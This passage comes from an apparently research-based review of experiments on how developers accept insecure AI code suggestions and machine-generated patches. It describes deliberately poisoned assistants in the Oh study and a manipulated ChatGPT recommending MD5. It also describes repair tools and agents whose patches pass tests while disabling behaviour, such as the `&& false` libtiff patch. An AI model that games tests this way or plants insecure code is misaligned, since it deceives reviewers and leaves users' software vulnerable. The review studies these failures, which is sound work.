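*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a closer test. The researchers split 30 professional developers from three companies, who had programmed for ten years on average, into three groups of ten. One group had a code-generation tool, which writes a block of code from an English description. Another had a code-completion tool, which suggests how to continue what the developer is typing. The third had no AI tool. All three groups could search the web. The researchers had set up both tools to suggest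 insecure code for the tasks, and did not tell the participants.

The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a domain name. Oh and colleagues scored the encryption task twice, once for the key and once for the *mode*, the rule for applying a cipher to one block of text after another. The tools suggested writing the key into the program, where anyone who reads the code can find it. They also suggested a mode that turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, so patterns in the data remain visible. The table shows the share of solutions that were vulnerable on each measure.

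| Measure | Code generation | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Address lookup | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the code-generation group, the ten developers produced 34 vulnerable results out of 40, and 33 of these came straight from the tool's suggestions, a false acceptance rate of about 80 per cent among professionals. This rate measures how often they kept an insecure suggestion once they had one, not how often an ordinary assistant would offer one. The experiment gives no acceptance rate for good suggestions on these points, so its results can't separate sensitivity from response bias.

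The database query seems to be an exception, since 90 per cent of solutions were vulnerable both with the code-generation tool and without any tool. Nearly all developers working alone joined the user's text to the command, the same flaw the tool suggested, so the tool could raise the error rate by at most ten percentage points. It did change where the mistake came from. All nine vulnerable queries in the code-generation group used the tool's suggestion, while five of the eight in the code-completion group differed from it. Comparing only the final error rates would have wrongly suggested that developers ignored the tool.

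Security knowledge explains little of the low error rates among developers without a tool. In the encryption task, four of them used the same web page, whose example happened to have a random key and a safe mode. In the address task, eight of the ten wrote secure code because they left a setting at its default, which was safe. The paper's text credits only one developer with a safe database query, and that developer made it safe by accident while fixing some errors.

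So the tool did harm largely because people used it instead of a better source. Most people in the code-completion group began by searching the web, since a completion tool is of little use on an empty page, and so they copied safe examples. Most people in the code-generation group asked the tool first and then checked whether the answer worked. Perry and colleagues saw something similar in the "/safedir" task, where people who wrote secure solutions either already knew how to resolve a path or found out online. Their participants with the assistant may have searched less. How much an assistant harms someone therefore depends on what that person would have used instead, which can differ between beginners and professionals for reasons unrelated to trust.

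### Security specialists and the other developers

Twelve of the 30 developers, four in each group, worked mainly in cybersecurity. The other 18 mostly built tools for analysing programs. Oh and colleagues list every participant's results, so readers can count how many of the four measures were vulnerable for each kind of developer.

| Group | Security specialists | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
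| Code generation | 12 of 16 (75%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| Code completion | 13 of 16 (81%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| No tool | 9 of 16 (56%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

Among the ten people who used the code-generation tool, the specialists did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Three of the ten had two vulnerable measures, and the other seven had four. Two of the four specialists were among those three. If expertise made no difference, four people picked at random from the ten would include at least two of the three a third of the time.

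The same table allows a rough comparison of whether the tools harm specialists and others equally. Compared with having no tool, code generation raised the share of vulnerable results by 19 percentage points among specialists and 60 points among the others, which would suggest that expertise protects. But code completion raised it by 25 points among specialists and only 14 among the others, which would suggest the opposite. Four specialists per group are too few to tell which is right. One specialist without a tool got all four measures wrong, and excluding that person would lower the specialists' rate in that group from 56 to 42 per cent.

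Oh and colleagues conclude that security specialists are not necessarily better at handling insecure suggestions. All four specialists who used the code-generation tool submitted an insecure key, and three of them also submitted an insecure database query. These results support the conclusion if it means only that specialists can fail. The comparison is much too small to show that specialists and other developers accept bad suggestions equally often.

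Their analysis of years of experience is harder to use. They compared people above and below four years and report that the less experienced appeared to write more secure code, but they found no significant correlation for any task. On the address lookup, 41 per cent of the more experienced developers wrote vulnerable code, against 46 per cent of the less experienced, while the less experienced did slightly better on the encryption key. These figures pool people who had different tools, so an uneven spread of experienced developers across the three groups could produce or hide a difference. It is also unclear how they measured experience. Thirteen of the 30 fell below four years, which is nearly impossible with an average of ten years and the reported standard deviation of 5.2, unless the split used some other count, such as years in paid work.

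Interviews afterwards showed that most of the specialists already knew about the security issues behind the tasks, though not about safe use of cryptography, and some had guessed that the study was about security. They said they had focused on making the program work because time was short. One specialist with the completion tool had chosen a safe encryption mode and then hit an unrelated error. While he was fixing it, the tool suggested a weak mode, and he accepted it. When he then got an error about the key's length, he also accepted the tool's fixed key because he did not feel like working out the right length himself.

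Another specialist came closest to writing secure code throughout. His database query was safe, but when he tried to generate a random key, he ran into errors, ran out of time and accepted the fixed key that the tool had suggested. For the address lookup, he added a check that rejects domain names containing either of two special characters. Oh and colleagues print this check as an example of secure code, but it allows semicolons, which also start a new command on Linux or macOS. His fix is plausible but wrong code written by a person, and it shows how hard such answers are to grade. Counting it as vulnerable would bring the specialists in the code-generation group to 13 of 16, even closer to the others.

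A third specialist rejected the tool's suggestions for two of the tasks because he did not know whether the tool was reliable. He said he would have used the code if he had known that it worked. He had not found the flaws in the suggestions, but by rejecting them he still ended up with a safe mode and a safe address lookup. The key he wrote himself was also insecure.

The participants did all of this in a laboratory, for 12 dollars, on tasks unrelated to their jobs. Many of them mainly used C or C++, but the tasks were in Python. They might well take more care at work, a possibility that Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) explored, among other topics, through interviews in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

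### Newer assistants and paid developers

The largest later experiment suggests that the harm Perry and colleagues observed does not persist with better models. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They analysed results from 159 people, of whom 128 were freelance or industrial developers and most of the rest were students or researchers. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third used the paid version and a third had no AI. Everyone built part of a web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links, with instructions to pay attention to security. Each working solution scored one point for each of five kinds of flaw it avoided.

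The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference favoured the assistant but was not significant (p = 0.077). Most of the gain came from two familiar problems. Insecure password storage fell from 40 per cent of solutions without AI to 17 per cent with the free version and 20 per cent with the paid one, and SQL injection flaws fell from 21 per cent to 7 and 14 per cent. In every group, however, at least 93 per cent of solutions were open to *cross-site request forgery*, an attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Only four participants reported addressing it.

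Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people who had not followed their assignment to use a particular AI tool or none, and then scored only solutions that worked. This removed 12 people from the free-Gemini group and three from the paid group, so the groups may have differed despite random assignment. The researchers also could not verify that the people assigned no AI had avoided it.

More experienced programmers wrote safer code in this study, but the effect was modest. For an increase of about five years, Jost and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.43 in their text and 1.23 in their table of estimates, and they do not explain the difference. The smaller ratio would raise the average score from 41 per cent of points to 46 per cent, and the larger would raise it to about 50. A developer with five extra years of experience would therefore avoid, on average, perhaps 0.25 to 0.5 more flaws out of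 five, and would still leave about half of the five in the code.

They did not test whether Gemini affected experienced and inexperienced programmers differently. They based their conclusion that the assistant "cannot fully substitute" for programming experience on the finding that experience mattered in the sample as a whole. That finding is compatible with Gemini helping beginners more than, less than or as much as experienced programmers.

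They do report average scores by security experience, which allows a rough version of that test. People without security experience averaged 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. Those with security experience averaged 1.81 without AI and 2.00 with paid Gemini. The gain was 0.69 points larger for the less experienced group, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −0.25 to 1.63, so it may well be due to chance.

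Surprisingly, security experience made no difference among the people without AI. The most likely reason is that a single course was enough to count as experience. In an online survey alongside their experiment, Oh and colleagues asked 238 people, mostly students, about their security background and had them look for flaws in two pieces of code. More than 80 per cent claimed some experience, but only 8 per cent found both flaws, and the correlation between background and score was 0.18. An experiment that groups people by such self-reports can easily miss an advantage that comes from knowing the specific flaw.

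Jost and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with GitHub Copilot by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, who gave 25 students and professional developers two tasks in C. According to this summary, solutions to the harder problems were more secure when participants had access to Copilot, but access made no difference on the easier ones.

Explicit security instructions seem to matter a good deal. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, had 80 freelance developers write code that stores passwords. A secure program stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, made with a deliberately slow method and a random value called a salt. Some freelancers received no special instructions, while the rest were told to use AI, to store the passwords securely, or to do both. Asking for security made the code significantly more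 secure, and people who received both instructions scored higher than people who used no AI.

Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students doing a similar task in 2023. Three of the students went wrong by turning down good advice they found inconvenient, not by trusting the assistant too much. One used every suggestion in a ChatGPT answer except its recommendation of bcrypt, a sound hashing method. Two others had trouble installing bcrypt or wanted to avoid an outside library, so they asked for something simpler and received code that used a much faster and weaker method.

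Paid developers often take an assistant's bad advice. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior in a Manipulated ChatGPT Study*, gave freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, an assistant resembling ChatGPT recommended MD5, an old hash function that lets attackers test billions of guesses. The study tested security reminders, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official guidelines, all of which improved awareness. But 32 per cent of the developers who had been warned about insecure AI suggestions still accepted a weak one and wrongly thought it was secure.

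If the study's 76 participants were split equally among its conditions, each condition had 19 people, and 32 per cent would be six of them. The 95 per cent interval would then run from about 15 to 54 per cent. Even 15 per cent would be a lot for people who had received a warning, so the study supports the claim that errors are frequent among paid developers, but it does not compare them with beginners.

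The later experiments separate the safety of assistants' suggestions from developers' readiness to accept insecure ones, which the early experiments did not. Assistants now seem to offer safer code for well-known problems such as password storage, and the average harm has faded or reversed. Developers' readiness to accept an insecure suggestion has not obviously changed since Oh and colleagues measured it. However, the experiments used different tasks and participants, so any comparison over time is loose, and none of them tested agents that write and run whole changes by themselves.

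### Believed and actual security

Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate the security of each answer. On every task, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on average than people without it, although their answers were less secure on four of the five tasks. In the encryption task, participants who wrote insecure code rated its security at 3.5 on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they didn't. This is the most direct experimental evidence of over-trust, as opposed to over-acceptance, but most of the participants were undergraduates.

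They also found that participants who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who didn't, with ratings of 1.5 against 4.0 in the "/safedir" task and 1.0 against 3.5 in the signing task. This pattern is suggestive, but only about four people with the assistant solved the "/safedir" task securely and only one solved the signing task, so the 1.0 is a single person's rating. Participants also gave their ratings after the work, so distrust may have led them to check the code, or those who knew enough to find the flaws may have lost trust when they found them.

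In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, four of the ten professional developers who used the code-generation tool had little confidence that they understood their own code. They checked that it produced the right output and submitted it anyway. All four, including two security specialists, had vulnerable results on every measure. Because they were already unsure of the code, a warning to trust the tool less might not have helped much. Familiarity made the developers more confident without making their code more secure. All three groups were most confident about the database query, which many of them wrote regularly at work, but nine out of ten developers working without any tool got it wrong.

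The freelancers studied by Jost and colleagues rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. These ratings are high for code that avoided about two flaws out of five. Both the ratings and the actual scores rose slightly from group to group. Because the developers without AI rated their code nearly as highly as the others did, most of the overconfidence in this sample can't be attributed to the assistant.

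## Reviewing machine-generated patches and labelled code

In the coding experiments, people chose when to consult an assistant and what to build around its answers. A developer reviewing a patch has fewer choices, since the code has already changed and the tests pass. The developer must decide whether the change is right. Researchers studied how people handle machine-generated patches years before language models could write them. Some also varied what they told reviewers about who or what wrote a patch, which helps separate trust in a machine from the difficulty of finding faults in code.

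### How a repair tool finds a wrong patch

Many older repair tools use a method called "generate and validate" (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020, *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*). The tool receives a faulty program and its tests, at least one of which fails. It estimates which lines cause the failure, changes them and runs the tests again. GenProg, one of the first such tools, deletes a statement, replaces it with one copied from elsewhere in the program, or inserts a copied statement. It repeats this until every test passes. The tests are the tool's only information about what the program is supposed to do.

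A fault in libtiff, a library for reading TIFF image files, shows how this goes wrong. A TIFF file can store a picture as a series of horizontal strips and record the size of each strip in bytes. In an uncompressed picture the strips should all be the same size, except that the last may be shorter. The library compares the first two recorded sizes and, if they differ, gives a warning and works out the sizes afresh. In outline, the faulty code looked like this:

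```c
if (strips > 1 && uncompressed && size[0] != size[1]) {
    warn("wrong strip sizes");
    recalculate_sizes();
}
```

If a picture has only two strips, the second is also the last, so it may be shorter without anything being wrong. The library gave a false warning for such files, and its developers fixed this by changing `strips > 1` to `strips > 2`. A repair tool called Prophet found an equivalent change, but it also found this one:

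```c
if (strips > 1 && uncompressed && size[0] != size[1] && false) {
```

The added `false` means that the code inside never runs. The false warning disappears, and so does every justified one.

| Uncompressed picture | Correct behaviour | Original code | `strips > 2` | `&& false` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strips of different sizes | No warning | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| Three strips, first two of different sizes | Warning | Warning | Warning | No warning |

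The patch with `false` passes all the tests, so none of them checks that the warning appears for a damaged file. A reviewer has to think of the case in the second row of the table without help from the tests.

Removing behaviour from a program is an easy way to pass tests that check too little. Ginelli and colleagues studied Kali, a tool that only deletes code, skips it or makes a function return early. They cite a comparison on a collection of Java bugs in which 4.6 per cent of the patches from one version of Kali were correct, and 16 per cent of those from another. They also point out that if a developer changes a feature and forgets to update its tests, a tool can make the tests pass by removing the new feature.

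But a reviewer can't simply reject every patch that removes something. In a PHP function that compares two pieces of text, the developers fixed a bug by removing an `if` statement. Kali's patch stops the same statement from ever taking effect, which is equivalent.

Wrong patches can still pass tests. In the SWE-ABS project, stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from recent AI agents. Older tools such as GenProg, Kali and Prophet often produced code that no person would write, while a language model's patch usually reads like a colleague's and comes with an explanation. The older experiments therefore show how people cope with wrong patches that pass tests, but they may well understate how convincing such patches are today.

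### What poor patches did to engineers and students

The largest of these older experiments, reported by Tao, Kim and colleagues in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), had 95 participants: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers from 11 companies, and 23 people, 20 of them developers, from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants tried to fix up to five real bugs in two Java projects they did not know. For each bug they received a good generated patch, a poor one, or only the name of the method that contained the fault. They could run the tests and were warned in the instructions that the patches might not fix the bugs.

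Both patches for each bug passed all the tests. The good patch, which Tao and colleagues labelled "high-quality", is the one that 85 developers and students had found more acceptable in an earlier survey. The poor patch is the other one, labelled "low-quality". These labels don't indicate whether a patch is correct. The good patch was a correct repair for only three of the five bugs, according to *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019).

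Three evaluators compared each submitted fix with what the projects' own developers had done. The table shows the share of fixes that were correct. "More experienced" means more than 4.4 years of Java programming, the average among the 72 participants who reported their experience.

| Help provided | All participants | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 48% | 60% |
| Good patch | 71% | 76% |
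| Poor patch | 33% | 45% |

Participants with a poor patch did 15 points worse than those with no patch. In a regression that controlled for the bug, the type of participant and years of Java experience, a poor patch lowered the odds of a correct fix by about 42 per cent, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The benefit of a good patch was much clearer.

The effects of both kinds of patch also varied widely from bug to bug. For the hardest bug, 70 per cent of the fixes submitted with the good patch were correct, while nobody else fixed it. In another bug, a loop crashed when it reached an empty entry in a list. The poor patch deleted the contents of the loop, which prevented the crash but also stopped the loop from resetting the other entries. People who saw this patch did as well as those who had only the method's name. Tao and colleagues suggest that people were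 suspicious of the deletion because it looked too simple. If so, poor patches did harm only when they looked like real repairs.

More experienced participants did better overall. Each extra year of Java experience raised the odds of a correct fix by about 13 per cent, and engineers had nearly three times the odds of graduate students. Some of the engineers' advantage may come from leaving out fixes they doubted. They worked online and could skip bugs, and they submitted only 68 of a possible 140 fixes, while the students submitted 216 of 220.

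The more experienced group did better overall, but a poor patch still lowered its share of correct answers from 60 to 45 per cent, the same 15-point fall as in the whole sample. Tao and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the help varied with years of Java experience (p = 0.55) or between students, engineers and Mechanical Turk workers (p = 0.57). Testing for such variation is the right way to check the claim that poor patches harm more and less experienced developers equally, but few of the coding experiments did so.

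The test was imprecise. Even if the 337 fixes were independent and spread evenly over three kinds of help and two levels of experience, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in harm between the two levels would extend about 25 percentage points either way. The test would probably have missed a difference even if experience had removed the whole effect of a poor patch, so the result is compatible with equal harm but does not establish it.

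The figures also don't give a false acceptance rate, because participants could edit or ignore a patch, and Tao and colleagues did not count how many kept it. Participants with patches took about as long as those without, so few can have simply pasted the patch in. The more experienced group got 40 per cent of its fixes wrong without a patch, so most of the errors it made with a poor patch might have happened anyway.

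### Choosing one patch out of five

Cambronero and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance. They gave six people five patches for each of two bugs, the libtiff and PHP faults described above, and gave six others only the location of the faulty line. For each bug, all five patches passed the tests, but only one was correct. The paper's title calls the 12 participants "developers", but they were doctoral students at MIT with at least four years of programming experience.

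Of the 12 submissions from the six participants who were given patches, seven were supplied patches used unchanged, one was a supplied patch with a small change, and four were the participants' own work. Few of those who used a supplied patch chose the correct one. Picking at random would have been right one time in five, so the participants showed little ability to tell the patches apart. Cambronero and colleagues had repeatedly told them that a patch could pass every test and still be wrong.

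Screen recordings suggest why the warning did not help. Participants spent only 21 per cent of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the code, the bug and the tests. They spent about 3 per cent on the patches that switched off a whole branch. Neglecting these made sense for libtiff, where such a patch is wrong, but in the PHP task it was the correct one. Participants could not tell the two cases apart by their rule of thumb, which was to prefer small changes, because whether such a patch is correct depends on what the program is for.

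Time may have mattered too. People with 40 minutes per bug wrote their own fix in four of eight submissions, while those with 20 to 25 minutes always relied on a supplied patch. However, only two people took part in the shorter session.

People given five patches often accepted wrong ones, but they produced about as many correct fixes as people given none, because the bugs were hard for everyone. Cambronero and colleagues did not analyse results by experience. They rated eight of the 12 participants as experts, based on how many features of C each felt confident using, but they used the ratings only to balance the groups. Knowing C well would not have helped anyone work out how large the strips in a TIFF file should be.

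### The same patch from a person and from a machine

Some experiments vary the stated author of a patch to test whether people judge it differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Ryan and colleagues had every participant review the same five GenProg repairs, but told half that GenProg had made them and half that a programmer called Bill had. They tested 24 students and then 24 professional programmers. The professionals had programmed for 16 years on average and worked in or for the US military.

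Before they saw any code, both groups were more willing to rely on Bill than on GenProg, but by the end this had reversed. Among the professionals, willingness to rely on Bill fell from 3.38 to 1.83 on a five-point scale, while willingness to rely on GenProg fell only from 2.73 to 2.46. The students showed the same pattern. GenProg's repairs are often strange, and participants apparently expected this from a machine but held it against a human programmer.

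The label had less effect on decisions about the code itself. Students rated a repair as more trustworthy when they thought GenProg had made it (4.87 out of 7 against 3.44), but the professionals' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change how long either group spent on a repair or whether they approved it for use. Each combination of conditions had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a large effect. This is at most weak evidence that students are more influenced by the label than professionals are.

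In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) considered it a weakness of an earlier experiment that it attributed such odd code to a human programmer, "Bill". In their own experiment, participants who were told that Bill had made the repairs saw real human repairs, and the others saw GenProg's. The 51 participants, who had programmed for eight years on average, approved 76 per cent of the human repairs and 41 per cent of GenProg's.

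Some of that gap must come from the code rather than from prejudice against machines, because the repairs differed as well as the labels. Participants wrote 90 negative comments about how GenProg's repairs would perform and 42 about the human ones, and they also found the reasons for GenProg's changes harder to see. The result also can't show over-acceptance, since Alarcon and colleagues chose GenProg patches that experts had rated as correct or at least viable. If those ratings were right, participants' main error was rejecting acceptable repairs.

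Two eye-tracking experiments also found that the stated author affects code review. *Biases and Differences in Code Review* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) found that reviewers were biased by the apparent author, even after controlling for code quality. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) found that people reviewed patches differently depending on where they thought the patches came from, although they were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. According to a later summary of that experiment, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when a patch was attributed to a machine. This could help if they ask what the tests leave out, since they may then think of the damaged TIFF file, but it could harm the review if they only check that the tests pass, which the tool has already ensured.

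### Attention, time and faults

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested how developers review code labelled as the work of a language model. The 32 participants worked at 20 organisations and averaged seven years in the software industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device recorded their eye movements. People wrote all the code before October 2021, but comments attributed some passages to a fictional chatbot called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the code was identical in both conditions.

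The label did not make people read more closely. Khojah and colleagues measured closeness by the length of the jumps the eye makes between resting points, since shorter jumps suggest more careful reading. Jumps were about equally long with and without the label, and the interval around the estimate was narrow (−0.07 to 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 7 per cent shorter to 11 per cent longer). Many participants said in interviews that they had been more thorough with the labelled code, but their eye movements did not show this.

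The participants did spend more time on the labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to the roughly 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, on a complex 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Some of the extra time may be due to the label's other contents rather than its claim about authorship, because it also included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that request in their review, and several compared it repeatedly with the code to check that they matched.

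The study does not show whether the extra seconds helped anyone find a fault. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file only to make the task realistic. They did not score how many people found them, and told participants so in advance. They also did not compare more and less experienced reviewers.

The experiment is therefore evidence against one simple account of over-trust, in which developers see that an AI wrote something and approve it with little scrutiny. These practitioners slowed down, and most said they distrusted language models to some degree.

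The interviews do suggest a subtler way for trust to cause errors. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, but 12 looked for different things when they saw the label. Those with more trust in AI expected sound logic and concentrated on readability and style, while those with less trust checked the logic. A test manager with six years of experience expected fewer logical errors in AI code than in human code and so trusted it more, but still spent longer on the labelled files. Someone who read the "/safedir" function with the same expectation might spend an extra minute on the variable names without checking what ".." does, and measuring how long and how closely they read would not reveal the problem.

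### How well people review human-written code

Reviewers miss many flaws even when no AI is involved. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found all the known flaws. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, though a sample of 30 is usually too small to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.35.

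Reviewers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so part of the difference between them was response bias. A manager who ranked these reviewers by the number of real flaws found would partly be ranking their willingness to report flaws.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether developers notice when code uses outside data without checking it properly, as the "/safedir" function does. Of the 146 participants, 105 reported at least three years of professional software development. Many who missed the fault at first found it after the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 participants still could not find it.

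Even if those 60 included all 41 of the less experienced participants, the other 19 would be professionals, or 18 per cent of the experienced group, and the true share is almost certainly higher. Detection also depended on how often people reviewed code. This agrees with the small study by Peitek and colleagues, in which weekly hours of review predicted performance far better than years of programming. Experience may protect reviewers mainly when it is experience of reviewing code.

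The effect of the warning distinguishes two reasons reviewers missed the fault. Some knew enough to find it but did not look until they were given a reason to, while others looked and still could not see it. An "AI-generated" label is at best a vague version of such a warning. It might help the first group if it prompts the right question, but it cannot help reviewers who are unable to recognize the fault.

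### Over-acceptance without special trust in AI

If an experienced reviewer misses the fault in the "/safedir" function 40 per cent of the time, whether the code is labelled as a colleague's or a chatbot's, she has no special trust in AI but still makes frequent errors.

The difficulty of finding faults is better supported here as an explanation than trust in AI. Reviewers miss many faults in human-written code, and experienced participants in the experiment by Tao and colleagues often failed to fix bugs even when they had no patch to mislead them. Programmers in the experiment by Ryan and colleagues initially trusted the machine less than they trusted the person. But the label experiments cannot decide between these explanations, because they measured attitudes, approval and reading time, not how often people missed the same fault under different labels. A decisive experiment would show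 more and less experienced reviewers the same correct and faulty patches under both human and AI labels. If reviewers place special trust in AI, they would accept both correct and faulty patches more readily when the label names an AI.

At work, developers may even trust colleagues' code more than AI code. Some practitioners interviewed by Khojah and colleagues said they review changes from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly. If labelling code as AI-generated removes that leniency, reviewers could check it more strictly than a respected colleague's code and still approve it with faults.

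An AI patch can also do harm when the developer has no special trust in AI. A developer given a finished patch may only check whether anything looks wrong with it, and skip working out what the program should do, which writing a fix from scratch would require. In a study by Tao and colleagues, participants given a poor patch knew it might be wrong but still did worse than those given only the name of the faulty method.

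## What experienced developers accept at work

In the patch experiments, researchers knew which patches were wrong, so they could count reviewers' mistakes. Workplace records show that a developer accepted a suggestion, or that a team *merged* a pull request (added the proposed change to the shared code), but rarely whether the change was right.

Let q be the share of AI outputs that are correct. As before, H is the share of correct outputs that a developer accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. Then

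- acceptance rate = qH + (1 − q)F

The record gives only the overall acceptance rate, and developers can have the same rate even if they differ greatly in how much correct output they get and how much wrong output they accept. Suppose two developers each accept 62 per cent of what an assistant offers. The first gets correct output 70 per cent of the time and accepts 80 per cent of it, along with 20 per cent of the wrong output. The second gets correct output half the time and accepts 84 per cent of it, along with 40 per cent of the wrong output. The second developer's false acceptance rate is twice as high, and about a third of the code that developer accepts is wrong, compared with about a tenth for the first.

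To separate the two cases, someone has to check independently whether the outputs were right. Researchers usually have only partial substitutes for this check, such as *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones. A revert usually means that someone noticed a problem, traced it to a particular change and undid that change instead of correcting it. Nobody would revert the "/safedir" function until they noticed that it opens forbidden files, which could take years. Developers also revert correct code, for example when a company drops a feature.

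Counting later bug fixes captures faults that developers corrected without undoing the whole change. However, it is often hard to tell which earlier change caused a bug, and the count misses faults that nobody has found. Experts can find such faults by reviewing accepted code again, but their time is expensive and they make mistakes too. In the security review experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, none of the 30 developers found every known flaw in a small application.

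### How people review pull requests from AI agents

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and AI tools alone reviewed another 23 per cent. People took part in reviewing only the remaining 16 per cent.

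Human-written pull requests fared much the same as AI ones in projects that had both, so the apparent leniency may not be specific to AI code. The table is based on Duma and colleagues' counts for those projects.

| Author | Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI tools | Reviewed by at least one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Person | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

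People reviewed about three in ten pull requests, whether an AI agent or a person wrote them. About 26 per cent of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 per cent on people's pull requests. Excluding these instructions and routine messages to other automated tools, people left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts still include remarks like "thanks". A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without comment.

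*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors whose work gets little review may account for it. The paper also singles out "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, before these operators had agents, reviewers looked at only about half of their pull requests. That rate has since fallen below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout.

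*On Autopilot?* (2026) grouped pull request authors by how much of the code they owned, which is closer to task-specific experience than years of programming are. Among pull requests that people wrote with AI, projects approved those from low-ownership developers faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Without AI, the pattern was the reverse. The lighter scrutiny of AI-assisted work is worrying if low-ownership developers are the least able to check it, but they may also have had simpler tasks. Because the study grouped authors rather than reviewers, it does not show whether experienced reviewers approve fewer errors.

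Quick approval is weak evidence of carelessness. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because the agents' changes were narrower. But pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments than people's.

### What reviewers ask for, and how they respond

Reviewers say they want stronger evidence for AI code than for human code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 58 per cent of whom had more than seven years of development experience. Each answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For human code, 28.5 per cent said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves. For AI code, 55.2 per cent said this, and fewer relied on test coverage.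 If part of a change remained uncertain, 19.4 per cent said they would block a human's pull request and 43.9 per cent said they would block an AI's.

A reviewer would catch the "/safedir" fault by reasoning through critical cases, so these answers are encouraging if they describe what people do. They may not, because the survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and people with strong views about AI code were probably more likely to answer. Even if all 261 responses came from the 3,873 email addresses the researchers collected, the response rate was below 7 per cent.

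Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes close to a decisive test of whether developers trust code more because it comes from an AI. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect code revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more of the incorrect revisions. This fits the view that reviewers miss faults mainly because the faults are hard to see.

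Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, argue that plausible AI code has a subtler effect on reviewers, who may relax and overlook poor design. They looked for *redundancy*, new code that repeats what existing code does. For example, an agent might write a function for checking file paths when the project already has a well-tested one. Someone who later finds a flaw in the logic may correct the original and miss the copy.

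The researchers used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, then scored how closely each new function resembled existing ones. Higher scores meant more redundancy, and the highest score in each pull request averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Reviewers nevertheless sounded more neutral or positive about agents' work. An automated classifier detected more neutral and joyful language, but also more sadness, in comments on agents' pull requests, and more anger and disgust in comments on people's.

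But the evidence that redundant code escapes notice is weak. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, while the tone analysis covers 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects. Huang and colleagues did not test whether reviewers were more positive about pull requests with redundant code. Tone is also a poor guide to judgement, because people may not bother to get angry at a program, and the instructions that Duma and colleagues counted would probably register as neutral. Redundant code can also work correctly, so accepting it is not necessarily over-acceptance. The researchers also did not split the results by reviewers' experience.

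### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

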